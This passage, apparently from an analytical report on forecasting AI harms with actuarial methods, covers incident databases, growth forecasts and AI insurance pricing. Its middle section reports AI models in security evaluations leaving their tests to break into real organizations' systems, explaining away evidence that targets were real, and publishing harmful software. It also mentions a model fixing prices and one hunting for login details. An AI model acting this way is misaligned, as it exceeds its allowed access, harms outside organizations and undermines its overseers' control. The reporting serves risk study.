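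Insurers can also reduce the problem by changing what they promise to pay, as St. Paul did when it switched to claims-made policies, which pay only for claims made while the policy is in force.

Suppose the six-year insurer had sold only claims-made policies. At the end of year 6 nobody has claimed for the hidden injury, so the insurer owes nothing for it under those six policies and needs no reserve for the missing 180. In year 7, claims for 18 arrive, and that year's policies cover them. The insurer can then raise its prices or exclude the product from year 8 onward. If it excludes the product, it avoids the other 162 and loses only 18 from not having known about the injury.

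Insurers can exclude a named cause from cover, as some have begun to do with AI. This protects them only on policies sold after somebody has thought of the cause. A broad exclusion, such as one for all pollution or all chemicals, can apply to a hazard that nobody has yet identified, but it also removes cover that customers want to buy.

A contractual time limit keeps occurrence cover but excludes very late claims. If the hidden claims cost 18 a year from year 7 to year 16, their total cost is 180. Covering only claims made by the end of each policy's tenth year, counting the accident year as the first, reduces that cost to 117, and a five-year limit reduces it to 30. The insurer can limit how long it is exposed without knowing the cause, but customers lose cover for the injuries that take longest to appear.

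These protections work only if courts and legislatures uphold them. The Lloyd's list of events not in data includes the removal of claims-made wording, the loss of specific exclusions, retrospective changes to policy conditions, and rulings that override an insurer's terms "for the greater good". An insurer that uses a time limit to avoid claims from a hidden disease still faces the smaller risk that a judge will set the limit aside.

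The injuries are the same under any of these contracts. If the insurer excludes the product in year 8, the companies that made or sold it bear the remaining 162, or the injured people do if those companies cannot pay. The insurer's reserves can then be adequate even though most of the harm is still to come.

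## What happens when AI incident counts are projected in the same way?

Researchers who want to estimate AI risk from past harm have no industry-wide claims records, so they mostly rely on two public incident databases, both compiled largely from news reports. Projecting these counts forward raises the same problems that actuaries face with claims. It also raises new ones, because few AI users or developers have a duty to report harm and nobody knows how much most systems are used. Recorded incidents can therefore rise while AI becomes less harmful per use, or stay flat while the harm grows.

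### Two databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers send in articles, and human editors group those about the same event into one incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the submissions.

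The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated database. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and that language models sort them and keep about ten. An incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

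Duplicates partly inflate the monitor's total. It collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

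Annual counts usually come from the smaller database. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022.

### What the databases lack

A researcher could arrange these incidents in a triangle, with rows for the year of the event and columns for the time since. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps revising its counts for past years, so a year's total changes after the year ends, much as an accident year's total does.

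The delays vary widely by type of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of one day and an average of 17 days for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) since 2021. For autonomous vehicles, the average was 170 days. MIT researchers who classify the database's entries report that systems for generating images, voice or video now account for about half of new incidents. A delay pattern estimated from earlier years, when vehicles made up more of the total, would overstate the delays for today's mix. Bornhuetter and Ferguson's insurer had the same problem with personal and commercial motor claims.

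These estimates leave out very long delays. Abraham and colleagues discarded as invalid any record with a delay of more than five years, along with records in which the report came before the event. Together these made up 8 to 13 per cent of records. Some were presumably errors, but the five-year limit would also exclude a harm that took six years to come to light.

The databases also have no equivalent of the number of policies in force. An insurer knows how many vehicles it covers, but companies rarely publish how many people use an AI system or how many decisions it makes.

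Insurance customers report their losses to get paid, but someone harmed by AI gains nothing from an entry in a database, and the company responsible may be worse off because of it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains that a company's written account of a harm could become evidence against it in court. He had hoped companies and governments would share their own incident records, but after eight years they largely have not.

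The law does little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a handful of leading developers and to extreme events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would create a path to federal incident reporting.

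Finally, an insurance claim has a cost attached, but a near miss and a fatal crash each count as one incident. Abraham and colleagues tried to weight 75 vehicle incidents by severity, using ratings already in the data. An actuary could not set a reserve from these ratings, which put 72 of the incidents in the two lowest categories and none in the highest, although the incidents included fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018.

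### The forecast of 6- to 11-fold growth

In January 2026 a group of forecasters projected that the number of incidents recorded each year in the AI Incident Database would grow 6- to 11-fold by 2030. They first had to estimate the full-year count for 2025, because they took their data before the year ended.

They divided the incidents recorded so far by the share of a year's incidents that had typically occurred by the same month. For example, if the database held 210 incidents for January to September, and those months usually account for 70 per cent of the year, the estimate for the full year would be 210 / 0.7 = 300. Dividing by 0.7 is the same as multiplying by about 1.43, which resembles a development factor.

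This factor mainly accounts for months that have not happened yet. Late entries for past years have had time to arrive, so those years' monthly shares are little help in estimating how many incidents from January to September are still missing from the database. The forecasters acknowledged that late entries made their 2025 count too low. They suggested measuring the delays from weekly copies of the database, which go back to March 2021 and would let a researcher build a proper triangle.

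The forecasters then fitted a growth trend using Poisson regression, which here multiplies the expected count by a constant factor each year. They gave recent years more weight, ruled out declines in the forecast, and allowed the growth rate to change in 2021, when counts began to rise faster. The database had opened only in 2020, so some of that change may have come from volunteers starting to collect current news instead of looking back for old cases.

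The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, growth of about 44 per cent a year. The recorded count grew by 52 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2024, so the forecast extends recent growth for another five years.

The headline growth multiple depends on the starting year. The forecasters' 90 per cent range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, and they divided both figures by 215. They describe 215 as the 2025 figure in their text, but list it under 2024 in their table. Dividing by their 2025 estimate of 302 instead would give growth of about 4- to 8-fold.

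They tested the method by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 from the data for earlier years. The last row of the table compares their forecast for 2025 with the count that Stanford HAI later published.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% |

All four forecasts were too low. Part of the gap for 2025 may come from differences in the data, since Stanford HAI's count for 2024 was also higher, at 233. In the three back-tests, the model's average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but the model had the lower average error because the baseline predicted only 160 incidents for 2024.

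These tests show that the method can forecast the count one year ahead with moderate error. They provide little evidence about 2030, because nobody has tested the method five years ahead. The forecasters also adjusted the width of their ranges until all three test years fell inside. Even without that adjustment, ranges that were right only 60 per cent of the time would contain all three outcomes about one time in five.

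The 2030 range is also puzzlingly narrow. It is about two-thirds as wide as its median, whereas the average relative width in the back-tests was 1.68, which apparently means that a range was 1.68 times as wide as the count itself. A forecast five years ahead should be less certain than one for next year.

The forecasts for individual types of harm showed errors sooner. The forecasters expected misinformation incidents to rise from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and discrimination incidents from 26 to 37. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that both fell in 2025. The forecasters also expected malicious use incidents to fall from 83 to 76, but Booth found that this category had grown the most since 2022.

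The forecasters acknowledged most of these limits. They said they were predicting recorded incidents, not all AI harm. They noted that one person had compiled half of the reports, that they had not modelled future regulation, and that growth would probably slow once most people who want AI are using it. They also expected European rules to raise the count at first by improving detection, even if the rules later reduced serious failures.

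### A test against compulsory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues set out to borrow methods from public health, where officials must often act on incomplete counts of disease. They could check the database properly for autonomous vehicles, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how far the vehicles drive.

The comparison ran from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, although Abraham and colleagues give its length as 85. The database had at most four vehicle incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, which means that one series accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other.

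Slow reporting did not explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues shifted the database's counts by up to six months in either direction. The counts matched best with an assumed delay of two months, but the correlation was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

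(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Much of this result comes from months in which the database recorded no vehicle incidents. These made up 54 per cent of months, and the phases could not match in any of them because California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about 13 times, or a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth by chance. The database therefore contained a little information in the months when it recorded any incidents.

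The counts diverged most after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in news coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a forecaster relying on the database could not have seen that a large fleet had stopped operating.

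The two sources differ in what they cover. California's reports include minor bumps, while the database favours newsworthy events from many places. Its 75 vehicle incidents included Teslas with a human driver in charge and a case involving the navigation app Waze. Because these differences explain some of the mismatch, the low correlation does not measure how many crashes the database missed, but it does show that the database's count is a poor substitute for a crash count.

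Using the mileage records, we can calculate a rate of about 1.7 incidents per million miles, based on 39 vehicle incidents in the database and 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly count was flat while the rate drifted down. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the count stayed up because companies drove more, not because driving became more dangerous. But the decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

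Abraham and colleagues learned more from reading the incident reports than from modelling the counts. They used the location of each incident and the company involved to identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so a fair test would need experts unfamiliar with it.

### Deepfakes and the date of the break

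No authority collects compulsory reports on deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had to find a substitute for exposure. They counted the "stars" users had given eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and halved each star's weight every two years. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They used these two measures and a time trend to calculate how many incidents to expect each month, then looked for lasting changes in the gap between the expected and actual numbers.

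The data covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The main break came in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and the adjusted level stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

Nobody had this year of warning in 2022, because the analysis used data up to 2025. The date is also unstable. When Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with different settings for the stars, the break moved to September 2021 or February 2022. When they divided the period more finely, the adjusted level did not rise clearly above its long-run average until January 2023. The database recorded fewer than one deepfake incident a month through most of 2022, so a few news stories could shift the result.

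The suggested cause does not fit the date well either. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but they write in their appendix that Roop set off a surge in 2023. The evidence is better for a lasting increase than for its date, because the increase appeared under nearly all the settings they tried.

Adjusting for exposure also made the latest figures look less unusual. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period in the analysis. Relative to the stars and searches, the rate was close to its long-run average. The tools may have become less harmful per use, or stars may be a bad measure of use, since someone can star a project without running it.

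Abraham and colleagues then forecast the raw monthly count for the next year with three standard models.

| Model | Forecast per month | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The highest forecast for next year is more than six times the lowest, and the ranges barely overlap. The models differ mainly in whether they treat the recent surge as a peak, a new plateau or the start of a longer climb. Like the ranges insurers calculate for their reserves, each range leaves out the chance that its model is wrong. Since three reasonable models give such different forecasts for next year, a single model's range for 2030 is almost certainly too narrow.

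### What a rising count can mean

The formula used earlier for insurance claims also applies to AI incidents:

expected number of recorded incidents = λ × E × p

Here λ is the rate of harm per use, E is the amount of use, and p is the chance that a harm ends up in the database. A forecaster who has only the count cannot separate the three. The next table gives three invented explanations for a sixfold rise in the count.

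| Amount of use | Harm per use | Chance of being recorded | Recorded incidents | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 6 | unchanged | unchanged | × 6 | × 6 |
| × 3 | × 0.5 | × 4 | × 6 | × 1.5 |
| × 3 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 6 | × 12 |

In the second row, journalists have become much more interested in AI, so the count greatly overstates the growth in harm. An editor at the AI Incident Database told Booth that closer media scrutiny accounts for part of the recent rise. In the third row, some harms have become too common to make the news, or too hard to trace to an AI system, so the count understates the growth. The count also understates harm from a cause that nobody has recognized, because p is then zero.

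Mengesha and colleagues analyzed a real case that resembles the second row. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
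| All conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The database's count grew sixfold, while harmful responses grew by about two-thirds and the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. Someone who extrapolated the count would have wrongly concluded that chatbots were rapidly becoming more dangerous. But the lower rate doesn't mean the problem was shrinking, because the number of harmful conversations still rose.

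These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot, and because the failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a probability of about 59 per cent that use was rising while harm per use was falling, 10 per cent that harm per use was rising, and 32 per cent that the data were inconclusive.

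Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem. Two of the general accounts covered so many people that the estimated number of harms in the 12 entries ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000. The two entries for 2024 covered one person each. A forecaster using this database could therefore report a sixfold increase by counting entries, or a several-thousandfold increase by counting estimated harms.

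### What such projections are good for

A projection of recorded incidents is most reliable as a forecast of how many reports will need processing. The database's editors can use it to anticipate submissions, and a regulator that investigates news reports can use it to plan staffing. They don't need to remove the effect of growing media attention, because the extra reports are part of their workload. The back-tests suggest that planning one year ahead is reasonable, with some allowance for a higher count than forecast.

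A projection can also serve as a baseline, like the expected claims that insurers compare with actual ones. If a forecaster expects 40 incidents of some type and 90 are reported, somebody should read the reports to find out whether the technology, the amount of use or the news coverage has changed. The comparison works best for narrow categories, because in a broad category a fall in one type of incident can hide a rise in another.

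Trends are more reliable than totals when the share of harms reported stays the same. If a database captures one in a hundred harms of a certain type each year, its total is far too low but its growth rate is right. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they compare one period with the next. The argument fails if the share changes, as it probably does when a subject becomes fashionable or a reporting law takes effect.

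To estimate how dangerous a type of AI is, researchers need a measure of its use and a count of its harms that does not depend on news reports. California's vehicle records provide both, so Abraham and colleagues could show how poorly the database tracked collisions. For most other uses of AI, nobody outside the companies has either figure.

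## What do recorded incidents say about AI harms that have not yet occurred?

If AI systems have not yet caused a certain kind of catastrophe, their record puts an upper limit on how often such catastrophes happen. But the limit applies only to systems that could have caused one, under conditions similar to future ones. The most capable systems are new, so there is little experience with them and the limit is high. Insurers that cover AI therefore rely less on past losses than on exclusions, caps on what they will pay, tests and scenarios.

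### Choosing the right exposure

If an insurer has had no claims and would have known about any that occurred, the highest plausible claim rate is about 3 divided by the exposure. The same calculation works for an AI harm once someone has decided which use counts as exposure.

Suppose people have run older AI systems for a combined 10,000 system-years and a newer kind for only 10. Only the newer kind can carry out a certain cyberattack, and nobody has recorded one. Dividing 3 by all 10,010 system-years gives a limit of 0.0003 attacks per system-year. Dividing 3 by the newer kind's 10 system-years gives a limit of 0.3, a thousand times higher.

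The older systems may still provide some information, for example about how often people try to misuse AI. An analyst could count each of their years as a hundredth of a relevant year, which raises the exposure from 10 to 110 and lowers the limit to 0.027. Counting each as a thousandth gives an exposure of 20 and a limit of 0.15. The analyst cannot tell from the incident record which weight is right.

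AI abilities can change quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, or increasing eightfold over a one-year insurance policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. With its help, the maker of Firefox fixed 423 security flaws that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Years without a catastrophic attack by earlier chatbots provide little evidence about a system with these skills. The months since April add less evidence than they might seem to, because Anthropic at first restricted access so that defenders could repair their software.

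Even if AI's abilities had not changed, the number of years on record would be a poor measure of exposure, because use has grown quickly. In an index that Trout and colleagues built, use of the most advanced AI grew about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025. If use grew by the same factor each year, 2025 accounts for 78 per cent of the three-year total.

### Where the insurance comparison breaks down

Many feared AI catastrophes have been named but have not yet happened, whereas an unrecognized cause of loss is already injuring people before anyone has named it. Trout and colleagues discuss biological attacks that AI makes easier, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over systems whose goals conflict with their operators' intentions. Because people have already described these dangers, insurers can exclude them and laboratories can test AI systems for the abilities needed to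 cause them.

People would also notice a sudden catastrophe quickly. If an AI system shut down a national power grid, the outage would be obvious within minutes, even if investigators took months to trace the cause. The chance that such a harm gets recorded, p in the earlier formula, is therefore close to 1. The lack of any such event in the record is good evidence that none has happened, so a reserve for past harm need not include one, although how likely one is in future remains uncertain.

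Some sudden events do go unnoticed, however. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organizations' computer systems months earlier.

### Security tests that reached real systems

AI companies set their models exercises against fictional targets to test whether the models can break into computers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first company to disclose such a case.

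Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents on 24 July, the earliest from April. The models were told during the tests that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models entered the real systems of three organizations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

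In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed, and it disclosed the incident in an alignment assessment in September. Anthropic thus discovered the April incident about three months after it happened and the January one at least six months after. Somebody who counted these incidents at the end of June would have found none at Anthropic, though at least two had happened.

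By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incidents came to light because one company's disclosure led another to look, much as a television program can prompt injured people to file claims.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta's statement, as Ortutay quotes it, gives no date for the test. Meta blamed a faulty setup at Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular also ran the tests in which Anthropic's first three incidents occurred, so the two companies' cases are not independent evidence of how often models break out.

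The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Anthropic had not predicted such events. It wrote in its September assessment that testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. But it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour. For example, one model had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation, and another had searched for users' login details.

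Anthropic concluded that the incidents, though not a new kind of failure, had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Insurers had similarly underestimated terrorism before 2001.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anyone compiling an incident database from the July report could have filed these cases under faulty test setups.

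These incidents also show how much the measured rate of harm depends on the choice of exposure. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. The company later simulated the main conditions of the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for that incident, took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent.

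The first rate is low mainly because few of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection, a reachable outside target and a task with no permitted solution. If future users often create those conditions, the second rate is the better guide. But it may not apply to real use either, because in every case the newer models first produced text correctly identifying their surroundings as simulated.

### How much reassurance the record gives

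In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues consider that too optimistic, because only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. But they describe the risk of many customers suffering losses at once as low for now, or manageable through exclusions, since most companies still use AI for narrow purposes. They expect the way companies use AI to change quickly.

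Trout, that report's lead author, was much less reassuring about catastrophe in the earlier article on regulation by insurance. The article describes AI as a fast-moving technology with "virtually no relevant case law or loss data". When a new risk is modest, insurers can sell a little cover, wait for claims and adjust their prices. Trout argues that this does not work for a catastrophic risk, because the first claim may be ruinous. On this view, years without claims are of little use for setting a price.

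*Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes a third position that combines both concerns, arguing that incidents per use are falling while the largest possible loss is growing. It infers the decline by comparing two indices, each set to 1 in 2023.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 |
| Use | 1 | 19.26 |
| Incidents per use | 1 | 0.196 |

The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about harmful content and banned accounts. The use index averages numbers of users, messages, text processed and business spending, with double weight on spending. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of these series each time, and it fell in 44 cases. In the other case, which left out both the database and the lawsuits, it rose sharply, partly because the companies' own figures for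 2023 are incomplete.

Leaving out one series at a time does not remove a bias common to several of them, such as a fall in the proportion of harm that people report. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting affects the database more than growing media attention does. They also acknowledge that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked.

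The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which fell by an average of 56 per cent a year. OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by about an eighth. The true improvement at OpenAI may have been larger, because moderation figures can rise when a company looks harder for violations.

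Trout and colleagues cite particular cases as evidence that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies. These cases are weak evidence that the odds of a large loss have changed, because the largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of incidents. The new abilities of models such as Mythos are better evidence, since they allow some attacks that earlier systems could not have carried out.

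Ordinary AI incidents can become less frequent while the average yearly cost of AI harms rises. Suppose an AI service causes 1,000 ordinary incidents a year at $10,000 each, and also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The ordinary incidents cost $10 million a year, and the large loss adds an average of $50 million a year. If ordinary incidents then fall by 80 per cent while the chance of the large loss doubles, the average yearly cost rises from $60 million to $102 million.

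An incident count would show only the improvement. The chance of going ten years without the large loss would be 99 per cent at the lower risk and 98 per cent at the higher one, so a decade without it would be little help in deciding which risk was correct. The record can therefore support confidence about common harms from present systems, but not much about rare and very large ones.

### How insurers cover AI without a claims history

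*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that never mention AI. This "silent" cover arises because a general liability or cyber policy may pay for a loss whether a person or a machine caused it. The insurer has then taken on a risk it never priced.

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers filed their own versions, and state regulators have so far approved more than 80 per cent of such exclusions. An exclusion lets an insurer avoid estimating a risk it can't measure, but leaves the customer to bear that risk.

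Other insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has insured customers against a model's performance getting worse. Armilla emphasizes false statements by chatbots, and Coalition emphasizes deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, often marketing material, so Leung and colleagues warn that it does not predict which claims insurers would pay.

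Policies written specifically for AI currently pay up to $50 million. A limit makes the missing data less of a problem, because the insurer only needs to estimate how likely a loss is to reach $50 million, not whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

Policy limits protect insurers less when one failure affects many customers. Three companies supply the underlying models for over 80 per cent of business use. If a fault in one model caused 100 customers to claim $50 million each, the insurer would owe $5 billion. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" of this kind.

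Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why selling more policies does not solve this. Let q be the probability of a shared failure, S the average loss per policy when it happens, and M the average loss when it does not. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q × (1 − q) × (S − M)²

If q is 1 per cent, S is $1,010,000 and M is $10,000, the average loss is $20,000 per policy. Selling more policies cannot reduce the standard deviation below about $99,500, roughly five times the average. Insurers can exclude failures of the underlying model, but to enforce that exclusion they need detailed logs to determine whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault.

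Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set a price by multiplying the average cost of a failure by its probability per use and by the amount of use. The insurer adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of shared failures, and adds a profit margin. It can estimate costs from similar accidents that didn't involve AI, since a data leak may cost much the same whether or not AI caused it. Hostile testing, in which experts try to make the system misbehave, can indicate how bad a failure might get. Tests that imitate normal use can provide the probability of failure.

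Suppose an agent fails in 3 of 10,000 realistic tests, each failure costs $500, and a customer will use it 100,000 times a year. The expected loss is 0.0003 × 100,000 × $500 = $15,000. Multiplying this by three adjustments of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 gives $35,100. Dividing by 0.9 to leave a 10 per cent profit margin gives a premium of $39,000.

Tests have an advantage over old claims because they measure the system the customer is about to use. But the limit for zero events still applies. If the agent passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and a customer that uses it a million times could have 300 failures. A test program of ordinary size can't rule out a one-in-a-million failure, which is worrying if that failure is very expensive.

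Xu and colleagues tested a more detailed pricing method on simulated customers. It scores each action an agent takes, for example by whether anyone can undo it, and combines the score with the value of what the agent could damage. The same action may be harmless when an analyst can only read files but disastrous in a bank's payment system. On 25,000 simulated tasks, the method's average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 for a flat price for each product.

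That improvement mostly shows that the method can recover losses generated by rules its designers chose. No insurer had paid claims for those losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, which suggests the rules are reasonable but does not show what real failures will cost. On records of real coding agents, the risk score ranked dangerous runs above safe ones only about 64 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

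Xu and colleagues also derive a formula for how many past tasks an insurer needs before detailed pricing reliably beats a flat price. The number is finite only if the agent has a defined job with limited permissions, so they conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. The number also grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, so if that loss doubles and everything else stays the same, the insurer needs about 16 times as many past tasks. Capping the loss therefore makes the price easier to learn, as well as limiting what the insurer pays.

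### Trout's proposal for compulsory catastrophe cover

Low limits and exclusions leave the largest losses uninsured. Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against specific catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude critical infrastructure failures, systemic failures among widely used AI agents, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would leave the risk with the same company.

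Trout prefers this to requiring many companies to carry around $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Under that broader requirement, insurers would compete for business, spend little on studying catastrophes, and mostly wait for claims. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few customers would have good reason to study the risk beforehand.

The market probably would not supply such cover by itself. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but probably not much more than $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. Ignoring expenses, an insurer that charges 8 per cent breaks even if it pays the full limit once every 12 or 13 years. Nobody has evidence that AI catastrophes are that frequent, so much of the price would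 reflect insurers' uncertainty about the risk.

The proposal therefore encourages AI developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American nuclear operators have one, and its members share an interest in preventing each other's accidents. If the developers refused, the government could threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

Trout adds that the law could require the insurer to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with government, so that someone at least names dangers that nobody has yet considered. Before 2000, for example, widespread warnings about computers misreading the date led insurers to exclude the resulting losses and press customers to repair their systems. That success is only partly relevant, because everyone knew when the fault would appear.

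A duty to search would be most useful for harms that have already left some trace. Anthropic's incidents were in its own records for months, and it found three of them within two days of starting to look. An insurer with the right to demand such a search might have found them in the spring. Searching records can't reveal dangers that depend on abilities no system has yet, so the insurer would have to rely on forecasts and experiments for those.

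Even $2 billion would cover only a small part of the worst cases. Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets can insure losses up to roughly $50 billion, and suggest that governments cover losses beyond what insurers and the AI industry can pay. American nuclear power already has a similar arrangement, in which insurers provide about $500 million, the industry as a whole provides about $13 billion, and the government acts as a backstop.

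Several co-authors of the later report share Trout's commercial interest in AI insurance, and their company sets a standard for AI agents. The compulsory insurance would also have to start before anyone could check its premiums against losses.

### What can anchor a scenario

One objection to pricing insurance from scenarios is that whoever writes the scenario can choose the result. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise a related doubt, arguing from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell how risky a particular AI company is. Trout replies that government agencies would have the same difficulty, and that insurers can still set prices by a company's size and industry or refuse cover to companies without basic safeguards. That is a reasonable defence of having insurance, but it does not show that an estimate of a catastrophe's probability is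 right.

Dividing a scenario into steps helps because researchers can measure some of the steps. The next table divides up an invented scenario in which an AI agent attacks an outside system and the damage spreads. The second and third figures come from Anthropic's September assessment, and the other two are made up.

| Step | Figure | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions a year when an agent meets a reachable outside target and has a strong reason to attack it | 10,000 | Records of use |
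| Share of these in which it attacks | 30% | Simulated exercises |
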